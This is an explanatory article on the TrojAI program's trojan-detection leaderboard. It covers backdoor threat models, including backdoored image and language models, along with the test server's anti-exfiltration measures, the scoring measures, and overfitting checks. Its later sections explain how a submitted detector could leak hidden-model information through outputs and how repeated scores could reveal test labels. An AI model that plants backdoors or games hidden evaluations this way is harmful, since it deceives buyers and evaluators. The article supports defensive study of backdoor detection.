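# The NIST TrojAI leaderboard: testing trojan detectors on hidden models

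## What TrojAI tests and how its rounds are organised

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a US research program on detecting hidden behaviour planted in trained AI models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, tested research teams' detection software and posted the scores publicly. It ran the tests as a series of challenges called rounds, each with its own task, set of models and leaderboard.

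### Trojans and the threat model

A trojan, or backdoor, is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The usual example, from NIST's project page *TrojAI* (2019), is a model that learns to read traffic signs. An attacker adds to its training data a few pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The model learns this rule along with all the others. It still recognises ordinary stop signs, so testing it on ordinary pictures doesn't reveal the trojan. But if a self-driving car uses the model, anyone can make the car run a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

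The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would notice the failures, but it can be an ordinary object. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians but labels anyone with a military patch a civilian.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the TrojAI program's final report, describes a buyer who has outsourced the building of a model and must decide whether to trust it. The buyer has the finished model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but little or no view of the training data or process. Anyone who downloads a free model from a site such as Hugging Face faces much the same problem, since an attacker can take a popular model, train a trojan into it and upload the result under a similar name. The buyer wants an automated check before using the model.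 TrojAI calls such a check a detector, which is a program that inspects a trained model and outputs the probability that it contains a trojan.

Under this threat model, the buyer never sees the training set, so searching it for poisoned examples was mostly outside the program's scope. Trojans in a network's structure, rather than its weights, were also mostly out of scope, because a buyer can fairly easily compare the structure with published designs. A detector needs the model file, so it can't help a customer who can reach a model only through a company's online interface.

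In TrojAI, a clean model is one that NIST and its partners trained without planting a trojan. It can still have faults. A badly trained model may regularly confuse two signs, and an attacker can often craft an adversarial example, an input that fools a model nobody has tampered with. Both can look a lot like a trojan from the outside. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major issue throughout the program. The test teams tried to limit them by training models to high accuracy and making them as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable, but false alarms persisted.

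### History and roles

IARPA presented the program to possible contractors in February 2019 and published its call for proposals that May. Work began in 2020. IARPA had planned a two-year effort, according to its article *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), but in 2022 it extended the program with a second phase that covered more kinds of AI and the repair of trojaned models. The contracted research teams finished in December 2024, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

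IARPA set the goals and held the contracts. The research teams under contract, which the program called performers, built the detectors. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led these teams in the last phase, with university groups working under them. NIST designed sets of models and ran the test server and the leaderboard. It had help building models and analysing results from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and Sandia National Laboratories.

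Teams without a contract could also submit detectors, and any researcher could use the published models. Reese and colleagues concede that they had hoped for more involvement from the wider research community. Their report is the fullest account of how the testing worked, but its authors are the program's own IARPA manager, test teams and performers.

### One round, step by step

The first full round, image-classification-jun2020, shows the basic design. (Round names give the task and a month.) NIST trained models to sort made-up traffic signs, superimposed on road scenes, into five classes, and each model did so with more than 99% accuracy. Half of the models had a trojan. The trigger was a single-colour polygon with 3 to 12 sides, placed somewhere on the face of the sign.

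NIST also built an experiment into the set to learn what makes a trojan hard to find, as described in its *image-classification-jun2020*. It used three standard network designs, two trigger sizes (around 6% or 20% of the sign's area) and two poisoning rates (around 10% or 50% of the images in the target class, which the trigger makes the model report). None of these three factors predicted how hard a trojan was to find.

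NIST then divided the models into three sets:

- The training set, 1,000 models, went out to the public. Each model came with a label, clean or trojaned, and with sample images. Teams used these models to build and try out their detectors.
- The test set, 100 models, stayed on NIST's servers. Teams sent in their detectors as containers, single files that hold a program and all the software it needs, and NIST ran them on the hidden models and posted the scores.
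- The holdout set, another 100 models, stayed hidden too, and produced no leaderboard scores.

The organisers needed a third set, the holdout set, because the leaderboard gave teams repeated feedback. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours and use each new score to see whether its latest change had helped. A team that keeps only the changes that help will, after enough submissions, have a detector fitted to the 100 models used for scoring, even though nobody on the team has seen them. Reese and colleagues compare this to gradient ascent by hand, meaning that a team climbs towards a better score in small steps. Teams got no such feedback on the holdout models.

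Round 1 ended on 3 August 2020 with a notice to participants, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). Detectors had met the success threshold on the test set, so NIST also ran every passing container on the holdout set. It then prepared to publish both hidden sets and open the second round with new training models.

A software bug caused four training models and two test models to be labelled "poisoned" although they contained no trigger. A detector that correctly judged those two test models to be clean would have had 2 of its 100 answers marked wrong.

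### From traffic signs to language models

NIST's *Spotlight* (2023) explains that after each round the agency judged how hard it had been and made changes. Sometimes it adapted quickly, as in October 2020, when the program dropped the second round and went straight to the third, partly over worries about false positives in the data. *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020) announced that the new models matched the old ones except for adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples. The test set grew to 288 models, and NIST reran every container that teams were still sharing with it.

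The triggers changed too. Some worked only on one class of sign, at one spot in the image, or in one colour. Others were colour filters over the whole picture, such as a sepia tone. Filters are hard to handle for detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger, because many of them look for a small patch.

In 2021 the program turned to language, with models that judged whether a text was positive or negative, picked out names or answered questions about a passage. The trigger was a word or a short phrase. Object detection followed in 2022. These models draw boxes around the things they find in an image, so a trigger can delete a box, add one, move one or change its label. In one of the program's pictures, the model finds every zebra in a herd except the one with a patch on it.

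The malware rounds, which began in December 2022, used triggers in data other than pictures or sentences. In cyber-pdf-dec2022, the models classified PDF files as malicious or not from 135 measurements, such as page count, and the trigger was a set combination of values in 3 to 30 of them. Later rounds covered Android apps and the network traffic of hijacked computers. Rounds on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to act by trial and reward, began in July 2023. One trojaned agent, a simulated vehicle, normally drove towards a target but headed for an obstacle instead when other moving objects flanked or tailed it in a certain way.

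TrojAI began testing large language models in April 2024 with the round llm-pretrain-apr2024, which used Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The first trojans were too easy to find. If the attackers' phrase was "mercury laboratory thermometer", for example, a trojaned model given only "mercury" would supply the other two words, because it had seen the phrase so often while learning the trojan. The test team then switched to trojans that alter the meaning of an answer. One such model answers the user's question correctly and then starts advertising an invented product. From June 2024, some rounds also tested the removal of trojans. These used a different score, fidelity, which combines the drop in the trigger's success rate with the share of ordinary performance that the model keeps.

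TrojAI had 27 rounds, not counting a trial round. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across them, about half with trojans. The models range from networks of a few layers to ones with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the split for eight of the rounds, using figures from Reese and colleagues.

| Round | What the models do | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image-classification-jun2020 | classify traffic signs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
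| nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021 | judge the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| nlp-sentiment-classification-apr2021 | judge the sentiment of a text | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| object-detection-aug2022 | locate objects in images | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| cyber-pdf-dec2022 | spot malicious PDF files | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| rl-lavaworld-jul2023 | steer an agent across a grid | 238 | 238 | 238 |
| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | continue a text | 12 | 12 | none |
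| llm-instruct-oct2024 | follow written instructions | 11 | 136 | none |

A high rank in one of these rounds is evidence about that round only. NIST cautions in the leaderboard's documentation, *Results*, that its scores do not indicate how good a detector is in general.

### Smaller training sets and open rounds

The sharpest change in the table came between March and April 2021, when the training set fell from 1,656 models to 48, while the task stayed the same and the test set barely shrank. Reese and colleagues write that the program cut the training sets to push teams towards more general methods. With a thousand or more labelled models, a team can compute statistics on each model's weights and train an ordinary classifier to separate clean models from trojaned ones. This can work very well on other models from the same batch, but a real buyer may have only a few comparable models or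 none. In the extreme case, a round offered one clean and one trojaned model, to test whether a detector could adjust to a new kind of model from one example of each.

The number of training models did not fall steadily. A round on network traffic in February 2024 had 48, and the follow-up round a month later had 384. For language models, the resources required probably mattered as much as principle. The 24 models that the final report lists for llm-pretrain-apr2024 take up about 305 gigabytes, compared with 123 for all 1,200 models in the first round.

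The sources also disagree about how many training models that round had. The final report lists 12, while NIST's participant page, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, mentions only two, both trojaned, and refers teams to Hugging Face for clean ones. If the page is right, participants received even fewer models than the table suggests. The test set had only 12 models, so a lucky guess on one or two could raise a detector's score considerably.

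At first, NIST ran the holdout set when a round closed, as in August 2020. Later the program kept all rounds open to submissions, and the test team ran the holdout set whenever it decided to check for overfitting (a detector doing better on the models it has already been scored on than on new ones of the same kind). Keeping rounds open also gave teams more time to tune their detectors to the test set. Five of the 27 rounds, including all three on large language models, had no holdout set.

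It is unclear whether the leaderboard still accepts submissions. NIST's instructions for participants, *Submission*, were still online in May 2026 without any notice of closure, more than a year after the performers had finished. For at least some rounds, a new score would no longer come from a blind test, because entrants could tune a detector on the models used to score it. Both hidden sets of the first round can be downloaded, and NIST's data record *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) shows that the agency released the test set of llm-pretrain-apr2024 in August 2025.

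## How a submitted detector is run on models its authors never see

NIST runs each team's code unattended on its own server, which the team can't log in to. Research code often breaks, and its authors usually stand by to fix it. Reese and colleagues concede that running on the server demanded more stable software than research teams normally write. It would have been easier for the teams if NIST had sent them the test models without labels and asked for a list of probabilities in return, which Reese and colleagues call take-home evaluation.

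NIST accepted that drawback because the program wanted automatic detectors. If a team had the test models on its own computers, people could step in whenever the software gave a doubtful answer, or decide for themselves which models had trojans. For instance, they could show a traffic-sign model pictures with various stickers on them and watch for odd answers. The score then wouldn't measure the software alone. Inspecting the models' inputs and outputs could also reveal what the triggers looked like, and the team could build that knowledge into its next detector.

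Hidden testing moves some of the risk to NIST, which has to run other people's code on government computers. NIST doesn't validate the containers beforehand. Instead, each team must name a contact at its institution when it registers, so NIST knows whom to call if a container does something unusual.

### From upload to score

A team starts from trojai-example, NIST's template for packing a detector into a Singularity container. (Singularity changed its name to Apptainer during the program.) NIST preferred Singularity to Docker, another container program, because it doesn't need root permissions, which give a program full control of the machine, and because it produces a single file that is easy to copy and archive.

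The team uploads its detector as a container file to Google Drive from its registered account and shares it with NIST. The file's name determines the round it enters and the set of models it runs on. Security policy forbids incoming connections to the test server, so the server checks Google Drive about every ten minutes. A new container joins a queue and waits until a slot is free and the team's waiting period has passed. If the team replaces the file in the meantime, NIST runs the newer version.

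When the container's turn comes, the server copies it into a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and share of the hardware. NIST's software then runs the container once for each test model. Each time, the detector must write its probability, a single number such as 0.75, to a text file. If the number is missing or unreadable, NIST enters 0.5, so a crash on one model doesn't void the whole submission. NIST then compares the answers with the true labels and posts the scores.

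What the container receives with each model has changed over time, as NIST's submission rules show:

| Rounds | Main inputs |
|---|---|
| 1–4 (images) | the model file, a few sample images for each class, an empty scratch folder for temporary files |
| 5–8 (text) | the model file, sample texts, a scratch folder, and the tokenizer and embedding that turn text into numbers |
| 9 (text) | the model file, examples, a scratch folder, the tokenizer, the round's training models, the detector's own parameter files |
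| 10 (object detection) | as in Round 9 but without the tokenizer, plus the clean dataset into which NIST inserted the triggers |

The last item gives detectors an advantage, since a buyer in TrojAI's threat model would have no such clean copy of the training data.

Teams had to update their containers whenever this interface changed. In October 2020 NIST could rerun existing containers on the third round's models because the inputs had stayed the same. When the program moved to text the following February, the old containers no longer fit the interface. TrojAI announced in *Round5 is Now Live* (2021) that NIST would ignore all of them, so teams had to upload new ones. Later rounds had their own versions of the template. In *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) told all teams to base their containers on that round's version.

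### Keeping the test models on the server

A detector has full access to the hidden models while it runs, so with an internet connection it could send them to its authors or download outside help. NIST therefore disconnects the internet-facing network during each run and blocks outgoing connections from the virtual machine.

A detector could also leak information about the hidden models through its log files, by printing a description of every model it examined or even some of the weights. NIST suppresses everything the container prints on the evaluation server, and states in its rules that it does this to prevent data exfiltration.

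NIST also isolates each run from the others so that a container can't interfere with another team's run or leave files behind for its own team's next submission. The test models are read-only, and NIST deletes the scratch folder after each run.

Reese and colleagues say the 12-hour limit on submissions is meant to stop teams from flooding the server. The limit also slows down any team trying to learn about the test set from repeated scores.

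The time limit keeps a stuck or very slow container from holding up the queue. When time runs out, the server kills the container, and each model without an answer counts as 0.5. The limit was 24 hours until October 2020, when Kulp-McDowall announced an increase to 36 hours because the third round had twice as many test models as the second, which had 144. The average time available per model still fell from 10 minutes to 7.5.

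This is more than enough time for some methods but barely enough for others. Reese and colleagues report run times for a detector from the International Computer Science Institute that computes statistics on a model's weights. It took about ten minutes to process all the models in the first malware round, cyber-pdf-dec2022. For object-detection-feb2023 it took more than 34 hours, because it extracted far more features and ran a computationally intensive matrix calculation on many of the weights.

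### Debugging and feedback

Suppressed logs make it hard to tell why a container failed, so NIST offers a smoke test server where teams can check that a container runs before submitting it for a score. This server uses a few models from the public training set, so nothing on it needs to be kept secret.

The smoke test server and the evaluation server are two queues on the same physical machine, with identical software, so a container that works in one should work in the other. As of May 2026, NIST's *System Architecture* lists limits of 30 minutes for a smoke test and 36 hours for an evaluation. Even a smoke test is slow, because the team must upload the container, wait up to ten minutes for the server to detect it, and then wait for the next update to see the result. Reese and colleagues advise teams to do most of their debugging on their own computers.

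NIST first ran detectors on six Nvidia V100 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, using four for evaluations and two for smoke tests. It later switched to four A100 cards with 40 gigabytes each. By May 2026, three slots were used for evaluations and one for smoke tests. Detector run times from early and later rounds are therefore not directly comparable.

After an evaluation, the public leaderboard shows several measures of how good the detector's probabilities were, along with the run time and any errors in launching the container or reading its answers. The main measures are cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily, and ROC-AUC, which measures how well the detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones. In October 2020 NIST added a 95% confidence interval for the cross-entropy loss.

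The team also gets two files that NIST doesn't publish. One is a log of the models for which NIST had to fill in 0.5. The other contains confusion matrices, which count how many trojaned models the detector caught and missed, and how many clean models it cleared and wrongly flagged. These counts depend on the cut-off, the probability above which an answer counts as "trojaned", so NIST calculates them for every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The team can use them to see, for example, how many more trojaned models its detector would catch if the team accepted a few more false alarms.

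These files give a team much more information than a single score would, and they make it possible to leak a little information about the hidden models through a container's outputs, even though network access and logs are blocked. A container could, in principle, output 0.1 for every model with one neural network design and 0.2 for every model with another. The team could then work out how many models of each design were trojaned by comparing the counts at neighbouring cut-offs. It would learn only totals, and the attempt would use up a submission and probably earn a bad score.

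### Making detectors reusable

In the early rounds, a container only had to produce answers. Its authors could ship it with settings tuned for that round's models, and nobody else could easily change those settings. This limited its value to a real buyer, whose models would differ from NIST's.

From Round 9, in early 2022, containers had to expose their metaparameters and learned parameters. Metaparameters are settings that people choose, such as how many steps a search takes, and learned parameters are values that the detector learns from example models. The team must list every metaparameter in a separate file, with its permitted range, or the permitted options if it isn't a number. It must also describe its technique, say what has changed since its previous version and identify the exact version of the code. NIST checks the format of these files before running the container.

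The same rules introduced a configure mode, in which a container learns from a folder of training models instead of looking for trojans. It saves the resulting parameters, which it can then use to examine similar models. Someone with a new collection of models could retrain an old detector without rewriting it. NIST hoped that detectors would eventually configure themselves from examples alone, but did not expect submissions at the time to do this reliably.

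These requirements add work that a team may not want to do for every experiment. The leaderboard therefore offers two kinds of submission, "test" and "dev", which run on the same hidden models. A "dev" submission skips the software checks, so a team can quickly find out whether a new idea works. "Test" submissions must support both detection and retraining, and only they count towards the official program results. A good "dev" score is still evidence that a method can find trojans in that round's models, but other people may not be able to reuse its software.

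### Running old detectors again

Because each container holds a working detector, NIST could archive submissions and run them again on other models or with other settings. NIST's *License* permits staff to use submitted containers for "internal, unpublished experiments", to help design future rounds and to publish more sets of models. It does not grant a general right to publish studies of other people's detectors. The final report publishes such studies, with team names, though many performers are among its authors and may have agreed separately.

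For three of the image classification rounds, NIST ran detectors from each round on models from the other two to see whether the detectors had become too specialised. It could run such tests only between rounds with similar enough tasks, because a detector built for image models generally can't examine a language model.

The exposed parameters also let NIST rerun old submissions with new settings. It built a system that reads the permitted range of each setting, launches many copies of a submission with different values and scores them all as the leaderboard would. Reese and colleagues describe how the test team applied this to a detector from the International Computer Science Institute, submitted to object-detection-aug2022. The detector uses gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, and has six settings that affect retraining. The test team varied one setting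 at a time, trying 128 values and leaving the other five as the developers had recommended. For each value it retrained the detector and ran it on 119 models, which gave 15,232 predictions per setting.

The detector was most sensitive to its learning rate, which controls how much each new tree changes the result. Across all the learning rates tried, about 10% of the answers fell on the wrong side of 0.5. When the test team varied the number of trees or their maximum depth instead, the figure was 5% to 6%. A second detector, from the team listed as Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, was also most sensitive to its learning rate, although the differences were smaller.

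Two detectors from one round provide limited evidence, but both were near the top of the leaderboard when the test team picked them. A detector's leaderboard score reflects only the settings its developers submitted. A buyer who retrains such a detector on other models would have to choose those settings again, and a poor learning rate could noticeably increase the number of wrong answers.

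## How detectors are scored: cross-entropy loss and ROC-AUC

NIST scores a detector using the probability the detector assigned to each test model and that model's true label. TrojAI first relied mainly on cross-entropy loss and later on ROC-AUC. These measures can rate the same detector very differently, because cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities themselves, while ROC-AUC depends only on how they rank the models.

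### Cross-entropy loss

For a test set of $N$ models, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label of model $i$ (1 if it has a trojan, 0 if it is clean), $p_i$ is the detector's probability that the model has a trojan, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The label makes one of the two terms zero for each model, so the penalty is $-\ln p_i$ for a trojaned model and $-\ln(1-p_i)$ for a clean one. In both cases, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to the right answer. The loss is the average of these penalties, and lower is better.

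Cross-entropy loss rises steeply for confident mistakes. A detector that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. The loss is 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, 2.303 at 0.1, 4.605 at 0.01, and infinite at 0.

A detector that can't tell trojaned models from clean ones can still score $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, by answering 0.5 every time. NIST set the success threshold for the first round at half of that, 0.3465. If a detector's cross-entropy is $L$, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers is $e^{-L}$. A detector would therefore score 0.3465 if it gave the right answer a probability of about 0.71 on every model. NIST enters 0.5 for any missing answers.

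Real detectors make mistakes, so they need to assign higher confidence than that to their correct verdicts. If a detector assigns the same confidence to every verdict, it must classify at least 89% of the models correctly to reach the threshold.

A few errors can dominate the average. In the first round, NIST mislabelled two clean test models as trojaned. A detector that rightly gave each a 0.01 probability of being trojaned would have received two penalties of 4.605, adding 0.092 to its average over 100 models, more than a quarter of the threshold.

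The loss would also change somewhat if NIST drew a different test set from the same population, so the leaderboard shows a 95% confidence interval next to it. For the first round's 100-model holdout set, NIST's interval figures ranged from about 0.08 to 0.13. A detector that scored just below the threshold could easily have scored above it on a different set of models.

In October 2020, Kulp-McDowall announced the confidence interval and the addition of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the label. Answering 0.5 every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. The squared difference for any one model is at most 1, so a confident mistake raises the Brier score much less than it raises cross-entropy loss.

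### ROC-AUC

ROC-AUC compares models in pairs. Take every possible pair of one trojaned and one clean model. The detector gets 1 point if it gave the trojaned model the higher probability, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. ROC-AUC is the average number of points per pair:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{1}{N_T N_C}\sum_{t}\sum_{c} s(p_t,p_c), \qquad s = \begin{cases}1 & p_t > p_c\\ \tfrac12 & p_t = p_c\\ 0 & p_t < p_c\end{cases}$$

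The index $t$ runs over the $N_T$ trojaned models, and $c$ runs over the $N_C$ clean ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each cut-off score, the curve plots the share of trojaned models the detector catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half.

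NIST's submission rules explain how a team can compute ROC-AUC from the confusion matrices it receives after a run. The matrices use cut-offs 0.01 apart, so the result can miss small differences between scores. If a detector scores a trojaned model 0.004 and a clean one 0.001, no cut-off separates them, and the pair counts as a tie.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has five trojaned and five clean models. A detector assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99 for nine of them, but gives one trojaned model only a 0.01 probability of being trojaned. The nine correct answers add about 0.010 each to the total loss and the miss adds 4.605, so the average over the ten models is about 0.470. This is above the 0.3465 threshold, so the detector fails, and the miss accounts for 98% of its loss.

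Now suppose the team clips the detector's output so that every probability stays between 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is now 0.105 for each correct verdict and 2.303 for the miss, so the average falls to about 0.325. The detector passes, although its verdicts haven't changed. If it uses the same confidence for every verdict, 0.9 gives the lowest loss because it is right on nine models out of ten.

ROC-AUC is 0.90 both times. Pairing each of the five trojaned models with each of the five clean ones gives 25 pairs. The four trojaned models that the detector caught rank above all five clean ones, which gives 20 points. The missed model ties with all five clean ones, and each tie counts as half a point, which adds 2.5. The total is 22.5 out of 25, or 0.90.

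A detector can also rank every model correctly and still fail on cross-entropy loss. If it gives every trojaned model a probability of 0.45 and every clean one 0.05, its ROC-AUC is a perfect 1, but its loss is about 0.425. A buyer who rejected only models scored above 0.5 would accept all five trojaned ones, whereas a cut-off of 0.25 would catch all five with no false alarms.

A third detector shows why cross-entropy loss can reasonably favour the less accurate of two detectors. It assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right answer on eight models and 0.4 on the other two, one trojaned and one clean. It is wrong on those two, but its loss is only about 0.224 because it was not confident in the wrong answers.

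| Detector | Correct at a cut-off of 0.5 | Cross-entropy loss | Brier score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on nine models, one confident miss | 9 of 10 | 0.470 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The same, clipped to 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 of 10 | 0.325 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Trojaned models at 0.45, clean ones at 0.05 | 5 of 10 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 on eight models, unsure on two | 8 of 10 | 0.224 | 0.07 | 0.96 |

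### Calibration, clipping and the change of measure

A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the models it scores at 0.8 have trojans. According to the program's final report, the early detectors were often on the right side of 0.5 but poorly calibrated, and cross-entropy loss penalised the poor calibration. Teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and quickly learned to clip them. According to the report, the loss also gave teams an incentive to keep their probabilities closer to 0.5.

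Some of this work was useful, because clipping corrects overconfidence, as when a detector assigns 99% probability to predictions that are right nine times out of ten. But clipping doesn't make a detector any better at telling trojaned models from clean ones, and it can discard information. If the missed model in the worked example had received 0.02 instead of 0.01, it would still have outranked every clean model, and ROC-AUC would have been 1. Raising every probability below 0.1 to 0.1 would have tied it with all five clean models and cut ROC-AUC to 0.90.

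A team can also calibrate its detector during training. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the weights of clean and trojaned models. Its one adjustable setting was the strength of regularisation, which keeps a classifier from relying too heavily on its training examples. They tested each candidate value 30 times, each time holding out a random 10% of the training models, and kept the value with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the held-out models.

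This works only if the test models resemble the training models. In Round 13, an object detection round, the two sets had different distributions and triggers. Huster and colleagues' main detector scored a ROC-AUC of 0.52 and a loss of 1.14. A variant that skipped one preprocessing step had a similar ROC-AUC, 0.55, but a loss of only 0.71. Both ranked the models little better than chance, and the main detector had the higher loss because its wrong predictions were far more confident.

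The final report is inconsistent about what replaced cross-entropy loss. Its chapter on test methods describes a switch to ROC-AUC as the primary measure because it summarises detection well and avoids the calibration problem. The conclusions describe a shift in focus to both measures, "to avoid penalizing uncalibrated probability". That reason only supports switching to ROC-AUC alone, because cross-entropy loss penalises poor calibration. Most likely, ROC-AUC became the primary measure and the leaderboard kept showing both. In 2024, Huster and colleagues reported both and described this as the program's convention.

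The final report doesn't give a date for the change. NIST's guide to the leaderboard describes a main table that shows each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy loss. Its list of previous leaderboards ends at Round 9, so the guide may have been written before the change.

### How the measures differ on real detectors

The choice of measure affected rankings as early as the trial round. *Cassandra (2020)*, a paper on a detector of the same name, reproduces that round's scores as of 10 June 2020. Cassandra led on both measures. Behind it, a submission from the team IceTorch had a lower loss than one from the team UCF-XR (0.2891 against 0.3149), but UCF-XR's had a higher ROC-AUC (0.9575 against 0.9320).

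The February 2021 image round produced a similar reversal. For a study of what makes trojans hard to detect, the test team selected detectors that did reasonably well on both measures, all of which came from two teams. The ten from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers averaged a loss of 0.326 and a ROC-AUC of 0.902. The four from TrinitySRITrojAI averaged 0.368 and 0.912, so they ranked models slightly better, but their average loss missed the old success threshold.

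The gap can be much larger. The final report lists these results for the International Computer Science Institute's weight-statistics detector in seven consecutive rounds. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the detector gave to the right answers.

| Round | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy loss | Mean probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
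| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 15, language | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

In Round 18, the detector ranked a random trojaned model above a random clean one 72% of the time, so its scores clearly carried some information about which models were trojaned. Yet its cross-entropy loss was 0.97, much worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 0.5 for every model. The final report attributes the detector's high losses to occasional high-confidence mistakes.

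A detector that stated 99% confidence in every verdict would need to be wrong on only about one model in five to reach a cross-entropy loss of 0.97. With 79% confidence in the same verdicts, its loss would be about 0.51, clearly better than guessing. The Round 18 probabilities would have badly misled a buyer who took them at face value, but they would have been of some use in deciding which models to examine first.

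Rounds 15 and 16 have the same ROC-AUC, 0.95, but the loss is more than twice as high in Round 16. Huster and colleagues' main detector did worse there, with a respectable ROC-AUC of 0.89 but a loss of 0.69, which is no better than giving every model a 50% chance of containing a trojan.

### What each measure leaves out

Cross-entropy loss rewards accurate probabilities, which matter to a buyer who has to weigh a single probability against the consequences of a mistake when deciding whether to install a model. A buyer can't determine from a high ROC-AUC whether a score of 0.45 means the model is probably trojaned or probably clean. That requires a cut-off chosen using labelled models of the same kind, and the buyer may have few or none.

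Even a well-calibrated detector would need correcting before use, because about half of TrojAI's models have trojans. Among the models it scores at 0.9, nine have trojans for every one that is clean. If only 1 model in 100 had a trojan, there would be 99 clean models for every trojaned one. The same score would then go to nine trojaned models for every 99 clean ones, so the real probability of a trojan would be about 8%. A buyer needs some idea of how common trojans are to make this correction. ROC-AUC doesn't have this problem, since it compares trojaned models with clean ones regardless of how many there are of each.

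However, ROC-AUC treats all ranking errors alike, though some may matter more to a buyer. The first detector in the worked example catches four of the five trojaned models without a false alarm. Another detector could give 0.99 to all five trojaned models and one clean one, and 0.01 to the other four clean ones. Its ROC-AUC would also be 0.90, but it couldn't catch any trojaned model without also flagging the clean one it scored 0.99. If trojans are rare and every alarm leads to an expensive investigation, the first detector is much more useful.

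The test team used both measures to choose detectors for its study because it wanted to exclude those that scored well on one and poorly on the other. By default, it required a cross-entropy loss below 0.5, a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, and predictions for more than half of the models.

ROC-AUC is also coarse when the test set is small. NIST's test set for llm-pretrain-apr2024 had six trojaned and six clean models, which makes 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. Each pair contributes almost 0.03 to the score, and a single trojaned model ranked below all the clean ones lowers it from 1 to 0.83. By July 2024, four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC in this round, so the measure could not separate them. The leaderboard columns that NIST documents include a confidence interval for cross-entropy loss but none for ROC-AUC.

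## Whether detectors overfitted, and how other research has used the design

Teams never saw NIST's test models, but every leaderboard score depended on those models' true labels, so teams could learn a little about the labels from each score.

### How scores leak information about hidden models

Suppose a test set has 100 models and a team submits a container that gives each one a 0.5 probability of having a trojan. The team then resubmits with one answer changed to 0.9. If that model has a trojan, the cross-entropy loss falls by about 0.006. If it is clean, the loss rises by about 0.016. The team can therefore work out the model's label from the change in its score. No TrojAI team is known to have done this.

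The container would need to single out a model the team has never seen. It could do this by computing a number from each model's weights and outputting 0.9 only when that number falls in a narrow range. A later container could use the number to identify the same model and output the answer the team had learned.

At one label per submission and one submission every 12 hours, learning all 100 labels would take 50 days. A team could go faster by changing several answers at once by different amounts. If it answers 0.9 for one model and 0.8 for another, the loss changes by about −0.011, +0.003, +0.011 or +0.025, depending on the two labels, so the team can work out both. Scoring by ROC-AUC would also reveal labels. With 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, raising one answer above the rest moves ROC-AUC from 0.50 to 0.51 if the model has a trojan and to 0.49 if it is clean.

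A team can also overfit by accident if it keeps a version of its detector that was just lucky on those models. On a set of 100 models, a 95% interval of about 0.12 either side of the loss corresponds to a standard error of about 0.06. Among 20 equally good detectors that made unrelated mistakes, luck alone would put the best loss about 0.11 below the average. Versions of the same detector share many of their mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller.

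### The holdout check in Round 1

NIST's first check for this kind of overfitting came in August 2020, when it ran five containers on the first round's holdout set. All five had met the success threshold, a loss below 0.3465, on the test set. NIST sent participants these results:

| Team | Holdout loss | 95% interval figure | ROC-AUC | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.225 | 0.098 | 0.971 | yes |
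| IceTorch | 0.233 | 0.083 | 0.969 | yes |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.117 | 0.920 | yes |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.123 | 0.895 | no |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.127 | 0.895 | no |

NIST concluded that participants had collectively not overfitted the test set, because "several" teams (two of the four) had beaten the threshold again. If the interval figures give the distance on either side of the score, only the two IceTorch containers were clearly below the threshold. Perspecta's container and the two that failed, which missed by 0.05 and 0.07, could each have passed or failed with a different set of models.

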